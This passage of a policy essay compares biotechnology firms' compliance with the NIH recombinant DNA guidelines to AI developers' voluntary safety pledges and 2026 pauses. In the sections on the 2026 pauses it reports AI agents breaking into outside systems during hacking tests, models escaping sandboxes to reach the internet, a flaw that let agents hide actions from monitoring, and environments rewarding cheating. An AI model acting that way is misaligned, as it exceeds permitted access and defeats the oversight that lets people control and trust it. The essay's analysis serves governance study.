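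But companies could also have kept complying because something else replaced the threat from Congress. The FDA still regulated drug makers. Scientists may have grown used to the precautions, or firms may have found that compliance helped them recruit staff and calm their neighbours, which would raise *b*. If *b* rose from 1 to 2, the firm in the example would keep complying at a cost of 2 even after the threat faded. The table lists observations that would help distinguish these explanations.

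| Observation | If falling costs explain compliance | If continuing pressure or private benefits explain it | Does the evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registrations by year | Most come after the exemption of July 1981 | Many come in 1980, before it | No, only Talbot's total for 1983 |
| Costly projects between mid-1978 and mid-1981 | Firms cut corners | Firms still comply | Partly, mainly from Lilly |
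| Work after 1981 that NIH had not exempted | Firms comply less than on cheap work | Firms comply about equally | No systematic record |
| Firms that needed no drug approval | Similar to drug makers once costs fall | Worse than drug makers if the FDA was the main reason | No, because there was no full list of firms |
| Internal papers on whether to comply | Managers stress that it costs little | Managers stress regulators, staff or neighbours | Only scraps, such as Biogen's papers on choosing a site |

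Lilly's conduct is the best evidence against explaining compliance by cost alone. Complying was not cheap when Lilly applied to grow 2,000-litre cultures in 1980, and the main bills in Congress had already failed. But Lilly still had to satisfy the FDA, so its conduct fits continuing pressure just as well as a sincere commitment to the guidelines. A maker of industrial chemicals that had gone through the same process in 1980 would be much more informative, because it would have had no drug approval at stake.

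For most other companies, falling costs are the simplest explanation for compliance after July 1981, because they are enough to explain it on their own. Sincere concern for safety can't be ruled out, since it would have produced the same behaviour.

Falling costs can't explain compliance before the guidelines were first relaxed, when a firm that wanted the natural human insulin gene faced something like the cost of 10 in the example. Under the condition, such a firm can only bear that cost or defect, but Genentech found a less costly way to comply by using a synthetic gene.

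## AI developers' record on voluntary commitments

Writers on AI policy usually tell a simpler version of the recombinant DNA story, in which scientists noticed a danger, paused, agreed on precautions and resumed work without a disaster. Biotechnology companies seldom appear in it, although their part of the history matters most for frontier AI developers, because companies rather than universities now build the most capable AI models.

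### How AI-policy writers use the precedent

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) credits the scientists' moratorium and the Asilomar meeting with preparing biotechnology for regulation. According to the paper, compliance was easier because "the industry had already integrated many best practices" by the time government rules arrived. The dates count against this claim, because Genentech was two months old and Biogen had not been founded when NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Cetus was in business, but most of the people working under the Asilomar recommendations were academics.

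Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is more sceptical. It credits Asilomar with keeping research from outpacing the understanding of safety, but doubts that AI companies could do the same: "Scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely hold back." Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article distinguishes scientists from companies but doesn't examine what biotechnology companies did. Lilly, a commercial firm, waited for permission to use larger tanks, though it had no close rival and needed the FDA's goodwill.

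According to Quartz, Paul Berg, who led the 1974 call for a deferral, also pointed out that the scientists of the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas many AI scientists work for private companies. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) similarly contrasts the scientists who gave the warning then with the business leaders who give it now.

Most other discussions of the precedent cover only scientists. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) presents Asilomar as a solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses recombinant DNA to argue that research can go ahead safely under controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Asilomar as a sign that scientists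 may accept limits on their own research. But instead of relying on goodwill, the treaty it proposes would have governments track AI chips and inspect how developers use them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* ranks Asilomar as one of the two most successful of six efforts it considered relevant to AI. The other was an attempt by Leo Szilard and fellow physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. In both cases, scientists gave up some freedom to experiment or publish, rather than a product that investors were waiting for.

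Some authors doubt that Asilomar is a good model even for scientists. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, held an invitation-only AI conference, published principles from it and later called for a temporary pause in AI research. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that this process "co-opted problematic aspects of the Asilomar model", in which experts set the terms of the debate.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. Genetic engineering might be a useful model if AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, while something closer to international nuclear controls might suit AI that requires great resources and depends on equipment governments can monitor. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so by his criteria the frontier companies currently resemble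 the nuclear case more than the biological one.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined later.

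At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of sixteen companies made promises that were closer to conditional restraint. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, as though every biotechnology firm had written its own containment rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites both sets of commitments in discussing the limits of self-regulation.

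Two studies from 2025 scored the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

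A zero in that study means a company published nothing that counted, not that it had no security. An AI company may also have good reasons to keep its defences secret, just as biotechnology firms did with their organisms and vectors. But the AI companies had made a promise to the public, and the public could not tell whether most of them had kept it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored the documents that twelve companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, and a company could fall short of them while meeting the letter of its Seoul promise. More worryingly, companies generally failed to specify what capabilities would make them pause development, so outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken its promise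 to stop.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared AI companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI. He asked the same six questions of each and graded the answers from "strong" to "failing". On accountability, for example, he asked whether an independent body could see what the governed party did, demand reasons and impose consequences. He graded the FDA's system "strong", partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorization. The AI companies' commitments had no external verification, and the companies largely judged themselves. Rost did all the grading himself and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases.

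These studies are more thorough than anything from the first years of the NIH guidelines, when nobody counted the companies that complied. But they mostly grade documents and institutions, so they can't show whether a company would stop if stopping were expensive.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported the change that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

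Under the revised policy, Anthropic still promised to pause if it had a large lead, which is when a pause would hurt it least. In terms of the compliance condition, the company had in effect announced that a pause would hurt it too much when rivals were close behind.

A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops and a less careful company carries on, the world may get equally dangerous models a little later from developers who take fewer precautions. A biotechnology firm could not have made this argument as convincingly. The hazard from Lilly's tanks depended mainly on Lilly's own conduct, so Lilly reduced it by waiting, whatever other firms did. With AI, much of the feared harm would reach everyone, whichever company caused it. But every company in the race can make this argument, including the ones that everyone else considers careless.

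Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, whereas a company under NIH's voluntary scheme could stop following the guidelines without telling anyone. Published frameworks make it easier to see when a company retreats from its commitments, although they did not prevent Anthropic from doing so.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some work later that year. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited version fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart.

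OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI had an interest in describing its sacrifice as large, but that much extra computing is a substantial continuing cost for a company of its size.

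OpenAI was also approaching a limit it had set for itself. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level. The company restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first public warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared the company's safeguards good enough for release.

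OpenAI published some evidence that the pause had been useful. It gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could also attack the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI showed conditional restraint by stopping work, improving its safeguards and testing the result before continuing. However, OpenAI set the condition, ran the test and decided that it had passed, whereas a scientist with a weakened host bacterium in 1977 had to send the survival data to NIH and wait for a decision.

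OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. The new version may well be stricter, and a framework written for weaker models probably needed revision. NIH also changed its guidelines repeatedly, but after 1978 critics could object in public before a change took effect.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests with their usual safeguards removed. An outside testing environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated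 settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August most of this training had restarted, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

Anthropic had paused some work earlier, without a public scandal forcing it to. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month after finding that it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that rewarded cheating, and allowed each back into use only after repairs. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

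Anthropic could itself expect to benefit from this work, because a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. Companies could also expect to benefit from the summer pauses, though to a lesser extent, because a company whose agents break into other businesses risks lawsuits and lost customers. Chemical firms similarly did better at preventing accidents, which hurt the firms themselves, than at cutting lawful pollution. The AI pauses were mostly about preventing accidents, so they are weaker evidence that companies would hold back where only outsiders would be harmed.

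OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the end of this pause. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the faults and restarted training on 1 October.

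OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

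The companies did pause, and they documented it far better than biotechnology firms documented their conduct in 1977, but the pauses were short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could stop for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. OpenAI's two-week pause used about 8% of that lead, and the 11-day pause about 6%. The 13 weeks that the UCSF group declined to wait for a certified plasmid would have used half, and Lilly's four months about two-thirds. One American company's lead over another may well be shorter than six months, in which case each of these delays would use a larger share of it.

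### The call for a slowdown and the White House accord

Anthropic said that a single company can put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but that stopping a race among companies requires coordination with government. It wanted that coordination to be lawful and verifiable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

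The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) describes three steps that Amodei proposed. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies and report on whether the companies kept their commitments. Leading companies in democratic countries would be allowed to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

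The newspaper supported a slowdown but thought it reasonable to suspect the companies of wanting relief from an expensive race, a comfortable cartel, or protection from outside regulation. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos also suspects an attempt to pre-empt government rules, as the model of Maxwell and colleagues would predict. The public can still benefit from such restraint, but only while the threat of a law remains believable.

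In September 2026 the signs that Congress would pass an AI law were mixed at best. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI regulations, and Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. But President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could "self-regulate". In 1977, by contrast, the health department itself had drafted a bill to regulate recombinant DNA research.

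On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development"). No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

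NIH's voluntary scheme of January 1980 also let companies make a public promise after the main bills had failed. The accord calls for an outside auditor, which NIH never required of companies. The value of the audit will depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the findings. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, kept its reports confidential, but it was backed by insurers and a federal regulator, and the accord has no equivalent regulator.

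### The two industries compared

The table compares AI developers with the biotechnology companies that followed the NIH guidelines. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on restraint by AI companies.

| Feature | Biotechnology companies, 1976 to 1983 | AI developers, 2023 to 2026 | Effect on AI restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rule-writer | NIH wrote and revised one set of rules | Each company writes its own framework | Hurts |
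| Clear threshold | Named experiments, containment levels and a ten-litre limit | Capability levels that each company assesses for itself | Hurts |
| Cost of delay | Months for some projects, often with years left before sale | Weeks so far, in a race where leads are short | Hurts |
| Number of rivals | Dozens of firms, but few working on the same product | A handful of leading companies, some of them in China | Helps agreement within the United States, hurts it between countries |
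| Credible threat of law | Strong from 1977 to mid-1978, then weak | Weak in Washington, stronger in some states and the European Union | Helps where local law is credible, hurts elsewhere |
| Outside verification | Checks on committee membership and a few plant visits | Some independent reviews, by invitation | Helps a little |
| Patents or finance as levers | Weak patent clauses, some pressure from lenders, and FDA approval for drugs | Pressure to grow before selling shares to the public, and no general approval before sale | Hurts |
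| Risk evidence over time | Reassuring, so the rules became looser | More alarming as models improve | Helps motivation, but hurts by raising costs |

An outsider with access to a tank can easily check whether it holds more than ten litres. OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to check because it depends partly on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could reasonably disagree about "many" and "hardened", and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to settle close questions in its own favour. OpenAI, however, placed Astra at the higher level within a month of first raising the possibility.

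AI developers have no outside rule-writer, but that could change. Ramos writes that Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind, is working on a partnership between government and industry to set safety standards. She fears that the companies would have too much influence over how it is run and funded. NIH had a similar problem, because it funded and promoted the research it wrote safety rules for, but it did not belong to the biotechnology companies.

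The small number of leading developers should make an agreement easier, as it did for the nuclear operators. But American competition law may hinder one, because rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Amodei's second step would need the government's permission. Biotechnology companies never had to negotiate with one another over the NIH guidelines, because each could follow what NIH had written.

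Financial pressure probably discourages caution among AI developers, whereas in Cambridge landlords and banks came to ask biotechnology companies for safety permits. Homeland Security Newswire describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to dominate the market before share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors might eventually demand proof of safety, especially after another break-in, but for now they have more reason to reward speed.

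The most important difference may be how the evidence about risk changed over time. Compliance became less burdensome for biotechnology companies as the evidence grew more reassuring, whereas better AI models have needed more safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring as its models became more capable, and warned in *Path to Astra* that later models would need more. Biotechnology companies faced a comparable test only from 1976 to 1978, the years with the poorest records.

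### How far the precedent transfers

The case for applying the precedent to AI starts with Lilly, which let NIH review its plans for larger tanks even though no law required it. A company will apparently accept a good deal of supervision if the condition is specific, someone has the authority to approve the work, and approval would lead to a valuable product. The pauses of 2026 suggest that AI companies are also willing to stop expensive work for a definite purpose.

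A safety condition can also lead to a better design, as it did with Genentech's synthetic genes. If Astra is less inclined than its predecessor to attack systems outside its task, stricter standards may have improved the product in a similar way. However, OpenAI's own test is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in actual use.

An agreement to pause AI development would be easier to police than the NIH guidelines were, provided that the companies or their governments agreed to let inspectors in. A biotechnology company could grow a forbidden culture in a flask without anyone outside knowing, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could use the chips to check whether developers were obeying limits on training.

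The first argument against relying on voluntary commitments is that the biotechnology record has no clear example of a company making a large sacrifice when it had nothing to fear from the government. Frontier AI companies also have close rivals, and when Anthropic reconsidered its promise to pause, it made an exception for cases where it has such rivals. The UCSF group, which knowingly broke the rules, was racing against Harvard, so in this respect it is a closer parallel to AI companies than Lilly is.

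Biotechnology was also lucky that the bacteria turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so a breach did little harm. If ten companies each have a 90% chance of keeping to a safety rule, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. That would have been tolerable with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but not if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, which is the type of harm that many of those calling for AI restraint have in mind. The absence of a recombinant DNA disaster is therefore weak evidence that a mostly obeyed voluntary rule would be good enough for AI.

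The case for applying the biotechnology precedent to AI developers is convincing for short pauses to fix a known fault, where the company gains from the repair and can soon go back to work. The case against is stronger for a long halt with no obvious end, because companies would need to trust rivals they cannot inspect and would lose more with every month they waited.

### Where law already applies

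Some of what AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024 is no longer voluntary. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A July 2026 EU law postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. American companies that want European customers must take these rules into account wherever they train their models.

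US states have acted on AI before the federal government, as Massachusetts towns did with recombinant DNA. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Ramos notes that other states are following California's example. WXXI News reported in October that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law makes a company's promise legally enforceable, much as Cambridge's ordinance did. But Cambridge adopted rules that NIH had written, while California lets each company write most of its own framework and weaken it later, as long as the company publishes the new version and explains the change. A developer in California can therefore be penalized for breaking its promise to pause, but it can avoid the penalty by withdrawing the promise first.
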